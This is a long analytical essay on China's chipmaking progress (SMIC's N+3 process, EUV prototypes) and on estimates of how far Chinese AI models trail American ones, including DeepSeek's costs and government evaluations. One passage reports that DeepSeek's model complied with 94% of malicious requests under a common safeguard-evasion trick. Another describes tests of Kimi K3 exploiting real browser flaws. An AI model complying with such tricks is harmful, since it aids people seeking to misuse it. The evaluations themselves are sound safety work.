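Three weeks later, on 23 June, Hutcheson's firm, TechInsights, reported in *Huawei Matebook Contains Kirin X90, using SMIC 7nm (N+2) Technology* (2025) that its laboratory had found the X90 to be another N+2 chip. The firm noted that Huawei had never explicitly claimed an advanced node for the laptop, and concluded that SMIC probably could not yet make 5nm-class chips at scale. The finding removed the basis for Hutcheson's projection of a seven-quarter pace, which had depended on the laptop.

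### The Kirin 9030

SMIC's next process, N+3, reached the market in late 2025. On 11 December, TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified it in the Kirin 9030, the processor in Huawei's Mate 80 Pro Max. In June, TechInsights had used "N+3" and "5nm" interchangeably. After measuring the process, it called N+3 a "scaled evolution" of SMIC's 7nm technology and "significantly less scaled" than the 5nm processes of TSMC and Samsung.

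Hutcheson's original forecast therefore looks better than his revision. By his account, he had expected 5nm in about the third quarter of 2025, and N+3, a process between 7nm and 5nm, arrived one quarter later. Bloomberg's forecast of nothing past 7nm before 2026 was right if N+3 counts as a 7nm process, and wrong by a few weeks if it counts as 5nm.

A rumour in China held that TSMC was secretly making, through third parties, any real 5nm chips that Chinese firms had. American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* (2026) reported the rumour and noted that no teardown had yet clearly shown a 5nm chip made by SMIC at commercial scale. The rumour doesn't fit the Kirin 9030. SemiAnalysis, which has built a teardown laboratory to compete with TechInsights, also identified the chip as SMIC's and the process as 7nm-class. SemiAnalysis would have gained from proving its rival wrong, so their agreement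 is unusually good evidence.

### Why N+3 is hard to label

The SemiAnalysis teardown, by the STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, includes the measurements behind the label. Designers build logic circuits out of standard cells, small blocks that sit side by side in rows. The spacing of the transistor gates sets a cell's width, and the height of the row sets its height. For cells with the same layout,

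transistor density ∝ 1 ÷ (gate pitch × cell height)

SMIC's N+3 has the same gate pitch as N6, a late version of TSMC's 7nm process, but its cells are 228 nm high, compared with 240 nm for N6. This 5% difference in height accounts for the whole difference in density between them. The same relation between cell dimensions and density gives a rough density for N+2 and reproduces SemiAnalysis's estimates for two processes SMIC has not yet released.

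| Process | Gate pitch (nm) | Cell height (nm) | Million transistors per mm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC N+2 | 63 | 252 | about 93 (calculated) |
| TSMC N6 | 57 | 240 | 107.7 |
| SMIC N+3 | 57 | 228 | 113.4 |
| SMIC N+4 (estimate) | 54 | 198 | 137.8, about the same as TSMC's 5nm |
| SMIC N+5 (estimate) | 53 | 170 | 163.6 |

On these figures, N+3 is a little less than halfway from SMIC's 7nm process to TSMC's 5nm process, which is why some call it 7nm and others 5nm. It is more clearly behind the leading edge, with about half the density of the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips.

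Comparing chips on a single dimension can make SMIC appear to lead the industry. The finest wires on its N+3 process are 32.5 nm apart, while those on the first chips from Intel's far more advanced 18A process are 36 nm apart. STEEL Team and colleagues led with this comparison and then called it cherry-picked. These wires only make short connections inside a cell, and SMIC needs quadruple patterning to print them, whereas TSMC uses double patterning on N6. N+3 is also 38% less dense than Intel's densest 18A cells.

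Density is also a poor measure of how well a chip runs. Apple's low-power core does 20% more integer work than the Kirin 9030's fastest core while drawing 1 watt to the Kirin core's 4.5, so it does more than five times as much per watt. The gap comes partly from Huawei's core design and partly from SMIC's process.

SMIC still has room to improve, but N+4 would need quadruple patterning on more layers than N+3. SemiAnalysis expects N+4 to take longer than N+3 did and to leave less margin for error. Epoch AI thinks an Ascend chip due in late 2028 will probably use N+4. Huawei would have reached 2nm by then at Hutcheson's rate of seven quarters per node, but N+4 would only match TSMC's 5nm.

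Huawei's plans for 2031 will bring another argument about labels. The company plans to stack layers of logic, which it calls LogicFolding, and says this will give it the density of a 1.4nm process by that year. It counts the transistors in all the layers above a given area of the package, which comes to 295 million per square millimetre. STEEL Team and colleagues use the same method to calculate a theoretical 460 million for an AMD chip in 2026, so Huawei will not have caught up by 2031 even if it meets its targets.

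### What ASML said, and what Reuters found

An EUV machine would spare SMIC much of this trouble. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, so a machine with ASML's standard numerical aperture of 0.33 has a theoretical minimum half-pitch of about 10 nm, compared with 36 nm for DUV. The tightest wires on N+3 have a half-pitch of 16 nm, which EUV could in principle print in a single pass.

ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, has repeatedly said that China is far from building an EUV machine. In July 2024 he thought China would struggle to recreate ASML's machines, Fortune (2024) reported. That December he told a Dutch newspaper that the export ban would leave Chinese chipmaking 10 to 15 years behind, according to TrendForce (2024). In April 2025 he said China would need "many, many years" to build one.

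By then a prototype EUV machine may already have been running. According to Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025), a team in Shenzhen that included former ASML engineers finished one in early 2025. It filled nearly a whole factory floor and generated EUV light, but had not produced a working chip. Two people told Reuters that the government wanted working chips from the prototype by 2028. People close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

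Reuters presented 2030 as years earlier than analysts had expected, but the analysts' estimate of a decade was for China to match the West on chips, which takes more than a prototype that has made some working chips. ASML built its first working prototype in 2001, and the first commercial chips from its EUV machines came in 2019. If China also needed 18 years, counting from 2025, it would make commercial chips in 2043, and if it needed half as long, in 2034. China should be faster than ASML, because it knows that the technology works, has hired people who built it, and can buy some parts second-hand. Jeff Koch, a SemiAnalysis analyst who used to work at ASML, told Reuters, "No doubt this is technically feasible, it's just a question of timeline."

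American Affairs was wary of some details in the Reuters report and noted that industry observers had seen no independent proof of the prototype, but still judged it highly likely that the team had made EUV light. The prototype shows how little Fouquet's company could see of the work, but it doesn't show that he was wrong about "many, many years".

### From a light source to a production machine

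In ASML's machines, a laser hits droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second and turns them into plasma at about 200,000°C. The plasma gives off EUV light, but it also throws out tin that dirties the mirror collecting the light. A chip factory needs the source to run at high power for long stretches, so it can't stop to clean the mirror as often as a laboratory can.

Lenses absorb EUV light, so the machine directs it to the wafer with mirrors in a vacuum. Even a very good mirror loses about 30% of the light at each bounce, which leaves less than 3% after ten bounces. The mirrors also have to be extremely smooth. The German company Zeiss, which makes them for ASML, takes months over each one, and Reuters' sources named optics as the main reason that the Chinese prototype lags. The team can reuse the stages that move the wafer and much of the automation from old DUV machines, but not the optics,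 because DUV machines use lenses.

A factory also needs masks, the patterned plates that carry the circuit design, and photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on the wafer. The machines that write the best EUV masks come mainly from IMS, which Intel owns, and NuFlare in Japan. American Affairs found no Chinese supplier with a comparable tool in production. Photoresist is difficult because each EUV photon carries about 14 times as much energy as a DUV photon, so the same dose of light contains far fewer photons. Chance variation in where they land can then break a line or join two together.

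Finally, all of this has to work at once, with each layer aligned to within a few nanometres while the mirrors warm up and the light source flickers. American Affairs considers this integration ASML's real advantage, and the area where its former engineers matter most. Hutcheson had argued that Huawei's $25 billion research budget was worth $93 billion at Chinese prices, and that a Chinese EUV machine was therefore "just a matter of time". Lower prices let Huawei hire more engineers with that budget, but they don't help it buy mirrors that Zeiss isn't allowed to sell.

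### The evidence from 2026

In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a prototype EUV light source and said that 90% of its components were Chinese. Li (2026) reports in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* that its output is only about 15 watts and that the company is three to five years from mass production. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kínai EUV fényforrás prototípust mutattak be* (2026) notes that ASML was using 250-watt sources in 2018. A machine that exposes 100 wafers an hour at 250 watts would expose six an hour at 15 watts if nothing else changed.

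The comparison is a little unfair, since Langdao's product page describes the model as a low-power source, and the company is developing a stronger one. But the claimed run of more than 100 hours is only about four days, and EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (2026) noted that all the specifications are the company's own. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, told Jo (2026), for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, that a Korean maker of EUV sources for inspection equipment could make similar claims. He said such claims would mean little for commercial chip production, and suspected that China publicised such prototypes partly to persuade Washington that its restrictions were pointless.

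China has made firmer progress on the older technology. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reports that by July 2026 China had begun producing its own immersion DUV machines, the kind SMIC now buys from ASML. Outsiders do not know how well the Chinese machines perform.

Current expectations for EUV run from before 2030 to about 2041, but they don't all refer to the same event.

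| Whose expectation | When | What would exist | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese government, via Reuters | Dec 2025 | Working chips from the prototype | 2028 |
| People close to the project, via Reuters | Dec 2025 | Working chips from the prototype | 2030 |
| American Affairs | Early 2026 | A working EUV machine | Possibly before 2030 |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | Chinese-made advanced lithography machines | Probably after 2030 |
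| Langdao staff | Oct 2026 | A light source in mass production | 2029 to 2031 |
| Experts interviewed by Jo | Oct 2026 | A viable EUV machine | Probably not before late 2036 |
| Frank Rohmund, Zeiss | Sept 2026 | China's own EUV machine | About 2041 |
| Fouquet, ASML | Nov 2026 | Chipmaking level with the leaders | 2036 to 2041, if the lag equals the time to catch up |

American Affairs bases its early date partly on unverified reports that SiCarrier, a toolmaker backed by the Shenzhen government, has had a prototype for a year and is building a production process around it. The journal also says AI design tools could shorten the work. The two latest dates come from Zeiss and ASML. Rohmund, who runs Zeiss's chip business, called 15 years a "reasonable estimate" and added that Chinese progress was hard to gauge (권, 2026, *자이스 "中 EUV, ASML 따라잡는 데 15년…수출규제는 역효과*). ASML owns 24.9% of that business,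 and both companies oppose tighter controls on DUV sales. Their case against controls is stronger if China is far behind but would speed up if cut off. They also know more about building EUV machines than anyone else in the table.

*中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远* (快科技, 2026) gives Fouquet's latest figure as 10 to 15 years, the same as in December 2024. If the figure were a countdown, it should have dropped by two years, but a measure of lag could stay the same because ASML and its customers keep advancing too. In December 2024, however, Savov and Wu put Huawei only about five years behind TSMC. They counted back to the year when TSMC first sold comparable chips, which is a fair way to measure today's products but doesn't predict how long it will take to replace EUV.

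The first public proof of a working Chinese EUV machine may come from a teardown. STEEL Team and colleagues could see in cross-section whether SMIC had used double or quadruple patterning, but not which wavelength of light. A Chinese-made chip with wires as closely spaced as those made on SMIC's N+3 process, but no trace of multiple patterning, would be hard to explain without EUV.

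## How far behind Chinese AI models were thought to be, before and after DeepSeek R1

Outsiders can examine Chinese AI models much more easily than Chinese chips. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the trained model for anyone to download and run. A laboratory in Washington or London can run the same tests on them as on American models within days of their release. Even so, Western estimates of the American lead have ranged from zero to several years, and in July 2026 well-informed analysts still disagreed about whether it was a few weeks or half a year.

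### Beliefs before 2025

In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body set up by Congress and chaired by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade. That October Nicolas Chaillan, who had just resigned as the US Air Force's first chief software officer, told the Financial Times that America would have no fighting chance against China in 15 to 20 years, and that in his opinion the contest was already over.

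If "already over" meant that China had the better AI, Chaillan was wrong. Epoch AI finds that American companies built every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025. His complaints were largely about slow Pentagon bureaucracy and technology companies' refusal to work with it, which are weak evidence of who can build the best model. Nobody can judge his forecast until at least 2036.

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, opinion shifted toward the view that China was behind. In *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, a June 2023 essay in Foreign Affairs, Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding argued that Chinese language models were well behind and relied heavily on research published abroad. In December 2023 Raimondo said that the United States was a couple of years ahead and would not let China catch up. Joe Tsai, the chairman of the Chinese technology company Alibaba,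 also put the gap at about two years in the spring of 2024. Schmidt put it at two to three years.

A two-year lead can mean two things. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) separates a backward-looking gap (how long ago the leader was where the follower is now) from a forward-looking one (how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level). Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, can't be used to check a two-year backward-looking gap in 2023, because its data start in January of that year. It does show how long Chinese companies took to match GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. A Chinese model first passed GPT-4 in May 2024, 14 months after its release and only five months after Raimondo spoke, so her estimate was too long if she meant that China needed another two years.

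In mid-December 2024, five weeks before R1 was released, Schmidt told ABC News that he used to think America was a couple of years ahead of China, but that China had caught up remarkably in the previous six months.

Some later accounts have exaggerated the old gap. In the summer of 2026 the German broadcaster DW wrote that China had gone from "up to five years behind" to a few months behind. The longest lag in Epoch AI's data is the 14 months Chinese models took to match GPT-4.

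### What DeepSeek released

DeepSeek is a Hangzhou company that grew out of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer. Its V2 model, released in May 2024, had 236 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) but used only 21 billion of them on each piece of text. This made it cheap to run, and DeepSeek's low prices started a price war among Chinese AI companies. V3 followed on 26 December 2024, with 671 billion parameters and 37 billion in use at a time. By DeepSeek's own figures, V3 scored 59% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 50% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 65% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

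DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. It made R1 by training V3 through trial and error to reason at length before answering, as OpenAI's o1 did. Its paper on R1 compared the model with o1.

| Benchmark | What it tests | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | School competition mathematics | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics problems | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| Codeforces | Programming contests (rating) | 2,029 | 2,061 |
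| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software bugs | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 30.1% | 47.0% |

DeepSeek ran the R1 tests itself but took the o1 scores from OpenAI's reports, because it could not easily use o1 from China. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department unit that tests AI models, later repeated some of the R1 tests. It scored R1 at 72.6% on GPQA, slightly above DeepSeek's figure, and at 25.4% on SWE-bench Verified, about half DeepSeek's figure. CAISI gets lower scores than others on SWE-bench Verified, probably because it uses different prompts, software tools and text limits. It scored OpenAI's GPT-5 at 63%, where OpenAI had reported 74.9%. But the gap between CAISI's score and the developer's was twice as large for R1, in percentage points. The claim that R1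 equalled o1 holds up best for questions with a short, checkable answer, and less well for long tasks that require many steps.

Even when one model exactly matches another, the size of the gap depends on which date one counts from. OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024, four months before R1, and released the full version in December, less than seven weeks before R1. It also previewed a stronger model, o3, a month before R1, but did not release it until April 2025. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that no Chinese model had yet passed o3.

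### The reaction, and who had seen DeepSeek coming

On 27 January 2025 Nvidia's shares fell 17%, cutting its market value by almost $600 billion. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, puts the loss across American technology stocks at $1 trillion. Investors were reacting to DeepSeek R1, released a week earlier, and to a cost figure published the month before. Many feared that if good models were so cheap to train, the world would need fewer Nvidia chips. That fear was separate from the question of how far behind China was.

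President Trump called DeepSeek a wake-up call. Italy's data protection authority moved to block the company's app within days, and Taiwan and Australia barred it from government devices. Those decisions were about where users' data went, a concern that would have applied equally to a weaker model.

Specialists already knew DeepSeek well in 2024, although the public and many investors did not, and Fortune's caption to Gul's article said that hardly anyone had heard of the company before early 2025. SemiAnalysis drew attention to V2's unusual design and low price in May 2024. The Financial Times profiled the hedge fund behind DeepSeek in June, and in November ChinaTalk translated a long interview with the founder, Liang Wenfeng, under a headline that called DeepSeek the "quiet giant" of China's AI race. All three relied on public material: downloadable models, detailed technical papers, a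 price list and the Chinese press. DeepSeek also previewed R1 on 20 November 2024, when it offered an early version to the public and said that it matched o1-preview on two mathematics benchmarks. As with SMIC's N+1 process, the developer had announced its work, and most of the people who were later surprised had not been paying attention.

No public account describes what American intelligence agencies had reported about DeepSeek before January 2025. In their published threat assessment of March 2025, the agencies said China meant to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030, but they did not say how far behind Chinese models were.

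Dario Amodei, the chief executive of DeepSeek's competitor Anthropic, made one of the better estimates at the time. He wrote in late January that V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older. He was arguing for tighter export controls and had an interest in playing DeepSeek down, but his estimate was specific, and the average gap that Epoch AI later calculated is at the bottom of his range.

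### Turning test scores into months

Epoch AI measures the gap by taking the best Chinese model available on a given day and finding the last date on which the best American model was no better. Scores within one point count as equal. Repeating this for every day from 2023 to December 2025 gives an average gap of seven months, ranging from four to 14. The four-month minimum is about the time between the releases of the o1 preview and R1.

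Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026, open-weight models were an average of four months behind closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so this comes close to a comparison of China and the United States.

Kimi K2.6 shows how imprecise such a figure is. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released the model on 20 April 2026, and it scores 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level in November 2025, with 153.5, so K2.6 was five months behind at release. Measured from GPT-5, which came out in August 2025 and scores slightly lower than K2.6, the gap is more than eight months. K2.6's score also has an error range of 148.4 to 159.3, which includes the 158.2 scored by GPT-5.5, released by OpenAI three days after K2.6.

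Epoch AI handles the uncertainty by resampling its test results many times. It counts the open model as having plausibly caught up with an older American one if the open model beats it in at least 5% of the resamples, which is a lenient threshold. Epoch AI notes that the gap would be six months instead of four if the open model's best-estimate score had to be higher than the American model's.

The same data can also yield a larger number. The open models trailed by an average of 8 points. Since September 2024 the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year, as Epoch AI calculates elsewhere, so

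8 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 7 months

Epoch AI also compares the 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. A reader can therefore correctly derive a lag of four, six, seven or eight months from the same dataset.

Some analysts give the gap as a percentage difference in test scores, which is a worse measure than time. Bloomberg Intelligence put the shortfall in Chinese scores at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3% by October. Scores bunch together as models approach full marks on a test, even when one model is much more capable. In CAISI's results, R1 is only 2 points behind GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge that both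 nearly master, but 57 points behind on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. OpenAI released GPT-5 less than seven months after R1, and that interval doesn't depend on the test.

### CAISI's evaluations

CAISI published its first comparison in September 2025, testing three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some public and some it had built with universities and other agencies. It found DeepSeek's best model, V3.1, behind on almost every test. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks. One of the American models did about as well as V3.1 across 13 tests and cost 35% less. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when they used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models.

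CAISI did not use these results to estimate the gap in months. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, summed them up as "DeepSeek trailing far behind". Three months earlier David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had said that China was perhaps three to six months behind. Lutnick's department ran both the tests and the export controls, while Sacks wanted American companies to sell more abroad and had reason to stress the competition. Both descriptions can fit the same test scores, since there is no agreed definition of "far behind" in months.

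In December CAISI reported that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the best Chinese model so far but only a modest improvement on V3.1. It beat GPT-5 on one mathematics test, by 93.1% to 91.8%, but scored 40% on Cybench, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5.

CAISI first quantified the lag in May 2026, after testing DeepSeek V4 Pro. It concluded that V4 was about eight months behind, roughly level with GPT-5 (CAISI, 2026). By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 was about two months behind, level with GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6.

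To combine its tests, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations, called item response theory. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties that best fit all the results together, then puts ability on a scale where every 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve 93% of the tasks that V4 has an even chance of solving.

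Most of the disagreement with DeepSeek comes from three tests. On the other six, all in science, mathematics and bug-fixing, V4 scored within seven points of GPT-5.5.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs, public) | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| PortBench (translating programs between languages, private) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
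| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, semi-private) | 79% | 63% | no score | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |

DeepSeek did not report any of the last three. CAISI had committed to its list of tests in advance, so it can't have picked them because V4 did badly. But its weighting affects the result, because it counts five subject areas equally, and hacking and abstract reasoning each had only one test. Across the nine tests V4 took, this would give half the total weight to the three on which it did worst. CAISI also estimated V4's hacking score from a subset of the tasks.

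A common explanation for such results is that developers of open models tune them to public tests, so the models do worse on private ones. Epoch AI thinks this is plausible and warns that its own four-month figure may be too low as a result. CAISI's table gives some reason for doubt, because GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, scores nearly the same as V4 on both the public software test, SWE-bench, and the private one, PortBench. The pattern therefore isn't peculiar to China. Either OpenAI also tuned its model to the public test, or PortBench is hard enough to separate models that score alike on SWE-bench.

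V4 was better value than V3.1 had been. It cost less to run on five of seven tests than GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model of similar ability and price.

### Kimi K3 and the claim of "a matter of weeks"

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which with 2.8 trillion parameters was the largest open-weight model yet. It topped a public ranking for web page design, ahead of every American model. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said American leaders had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that the gap had narrowed to "something approaching a matter of weeks", as quoted in Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Sacks called the result "concerning" and used it to argue for light regulation at home, according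 to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

The estimate of "weeks" comes from the benchmark results that Moonshot published. K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8, which was 49 days old, on 30 of the 35 benchmarks, but it beat Anthropic's newer Fable 5 on only 12. scaling01 points out that Moonshot's list had no tests of hacking, biology or long documents, and little serious mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, K3 scored below a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

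scaling01 then measured K3's lag on two indexes. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gives 58% of its index to short coding problems and tasks in which a model acts as an agent, and on that index K3 was less than two months behind. On Epoch AI's, using a preliminary score, it was about five.

| Who | What they compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's figures, according to CAISI | DeepSeek V4, on tests DeepSeek chose | About 2 months |
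| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4, including private tests | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Best open and best closed models | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| Fedasiuk, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | "A matter of weeks" |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 on Artificial Analysis's index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 on Epoch AI's index | 4.4 to 5.3 months |

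The British government's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested K3 a week after its release, but only for hacking skills (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). They asked it to exploit 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. K3 never took full control of the target, while the best American models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, though it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts.

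This supports Amodei's claim in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) set his remark beside the arrival of K3 ten weeks later, as if K3 had made it out of date. But Amodei was talking about hacking, and K3's best results were in web design and other coding. The two agencies did not give their findings in months, so his range remains untested. The British institute had earlier estimated that open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

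By then CAISI was publishing less. In June the administration told it to pause public reports on its model reviews, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Its director resigned in July. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, complained to Lutnick about both and cited "some experts" who put Chinese models three to six months behind. That gap is shorter than the only figure CAISI had published.

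All these estimates compare models whose scores are public, and American companies sometimes hold back their best models. Anthropic announced its Mythos Preview model in April 2026 but gave only selected partners access. scaling01 estimates that it would score 161 on Epoch AI's index, more than five points above K3. Leaving it out doesn't change the backward-looking gap, because K3 had not reached that level, but it greatly affects the forward-looking one. If recent trends continue, scaling01 expects Moonshot to match Mythos Preview around 23 December 2026, eight and a half months after Anthropic announced it.

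## What DeepSeek spent, which chips it used and what it copied

The cost figure that frightened investors in January 2025 came from a small table near the start of the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek reported that training V3 had taken 2.788 million hours of work by Nvidia H800 chips, and it assumed that an H800 rents for $2 an hour:

2,788,000 × $2 = $5.576 million

Most of those hours, 2.664 million, went on pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. DeepSeek said this took less than two months on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, which is consistent with the reported hours, since 2.664 million hours spread over 2,048 chips is 54 days. It used another 119,000 hours to train the model to handle long documents, and 5,000 for post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant.

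Below the table, DeepSeek warned that the figure covered only the "official training" and excluded earlier research and trial runs. The figure also leaves out wages and the price of the chips. Buying 2,048 chips at about $25,000 each, a typical price for Nvidia's Hopper generation, would have cost $51 million, nine times the hypothetical rent.

### How a rental bill became the price of a model

Many readers took the $5.6 million as the whole cost of V3 and compared it with everything an American company spends. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), a scholarly paper written within weeks of R1's release, put V3's cost at one-fiftieth that of comparable models, which would put theirs at about $280 million. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that training foundation models had cost "much more" than $100 million, according to CTV News.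 But SemiAnalysis's *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) put the training cost of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the tens of millions.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B allows a fairer comparison, because Meta also published its chip-hours. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) puts the total at 30.84 million H100 hours, for a model that performed no better than V3. At the same $2 an hour, that comes to $62 million. V3's final run therefore cost about one-eleventh as much as Llama's, which is a big saving but far less than fiftyfold.

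Nearly all of that saving comes from V3's design. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters on every token (a word or piece of a word), while V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion. The ratio of 405 to 37 is also about 11. DeepSeek had used the same kind of design in V2 eight months earlier, so anyone who had studied V2 could have expected a cheap successor.

The main objection to the popular comparison, made in CSIS's *DeepSeek*, is that the published figure omits the hundreds of experiments DeepSeek needed before the final run. CSIS also says the figure leaves out post-training, but DeepSeek's table includes 5,000 hours of it.

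Some of the corrections overstated V3's cost. Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek had spent about $1.6 billion on servers, plus $944 million on running them. DeepSeek and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, used those servers for all their computing, including financial trading and answering users' questions, so only part of the expense belongs to V3. But TechSpot presented the $1.6 billion as DeepSeek's true cost and compared it with the $5.576 million, and Deccan Herald did much the same with a figure of $1.3 billion.

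The full cost of developing V3 lies between the two figures, but nobody outside the company knows where. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* gives outside estimates from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars.

The $294,000 in that title is what DeepSeek says it cost to turn V3 into R1. DeepSeek first disclosed the figure in September 2025, when Nature published the peer-reviewed account of R1, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The supplement, which DeepSeek also added to its own paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), breaks down the cost.

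| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, an experimental first version | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Preparing training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 itself | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

This figure is also easy to misread. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* pointed out that the $294,000 comes on top of the roughly $6 million spent on V3, the base model R1 depends on. The $294,000 also excludes the preparatory experiments that DeepSeek ran on a smaller model with older A100 chips.

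### Whether the declared chips were enough

Many people suspected that DeepSeek had used far more chips than it admitted. Outsiders can test part of this, because the work of training a model depends on how many parameters it uses and how much text it reads. Each token takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter: two to make a prediction and four to learn from the error. DeepSeek says V3 read 14.8 trillion tokens, so pre-training took about

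6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Dividing the operations needed to train V3 by 2,048 chips and 54 days gives 343 trillion operations a second per chip. The H800 calculates as fast as the H100, so its rated speed is 1,979 trillion operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic and about half that in 16-bit. DeepSeek used a mixture of the two, and needed 17% of the 8-bit speed or 35% of the 16-bit speed. The same calculation for Llama, which was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, gives 341 trillion operations a second per chip. DeepSeek's rate was therefore ordinary, and it did not need hidden chips to finish V3 in the time it reported.

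*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) reached a similar answer by a different method. It estimated the amount of training text with a rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, which gives 13.4 trillion tokens, instead of using DeepSeek's figure. It then calculated that training would take 2.5 million chip-hours, 10% below DeepSeek's total. Its cost estimate was only $2.9 million because it assumed cheaper computing.

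In January 2025, Patel and colleagues alleged that DeepSeek's silence about how much computing R1 took was "not an accident", and that a figure would show the company had more chips than it let on. DeepSeek eventually gave a figure of 512 H800s, a quarter of the V3 cluster, for about 12 days.

R1-Zero accounts for most of that time. It trained for 10,400 steps and generated 512 answers in each, for a total of 5.3 million. If the answers averaged 10,000 tokens, and each token took ten operations per active parameter (two to generate it, two to compare it with a reference copy of the model, and six to train on it), the work comes to about 2 × 10²² operations. Over 101,000 chip-hours, each chip had to perform about 54 trillion operations a second, less than a sixth of the rate in V3's pre-training. Chips are much less efficient at generating text than at training, but a rate this low leaves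 ample room for that. DeepSeek's figure is believable, and the suspicion that R1 must have needed a much larger cluster looks wrong.

These calculations cannot prove that DeepSeek used only the chips it declared. Anyone can download V3 and count its parameters, but the model file does not show how much text V3 was trained on or how many failed runs came before it. The calculations also cannot show whether DeepSeek used H800s or H100s.

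### Rival counts of DeepSeek's hardware

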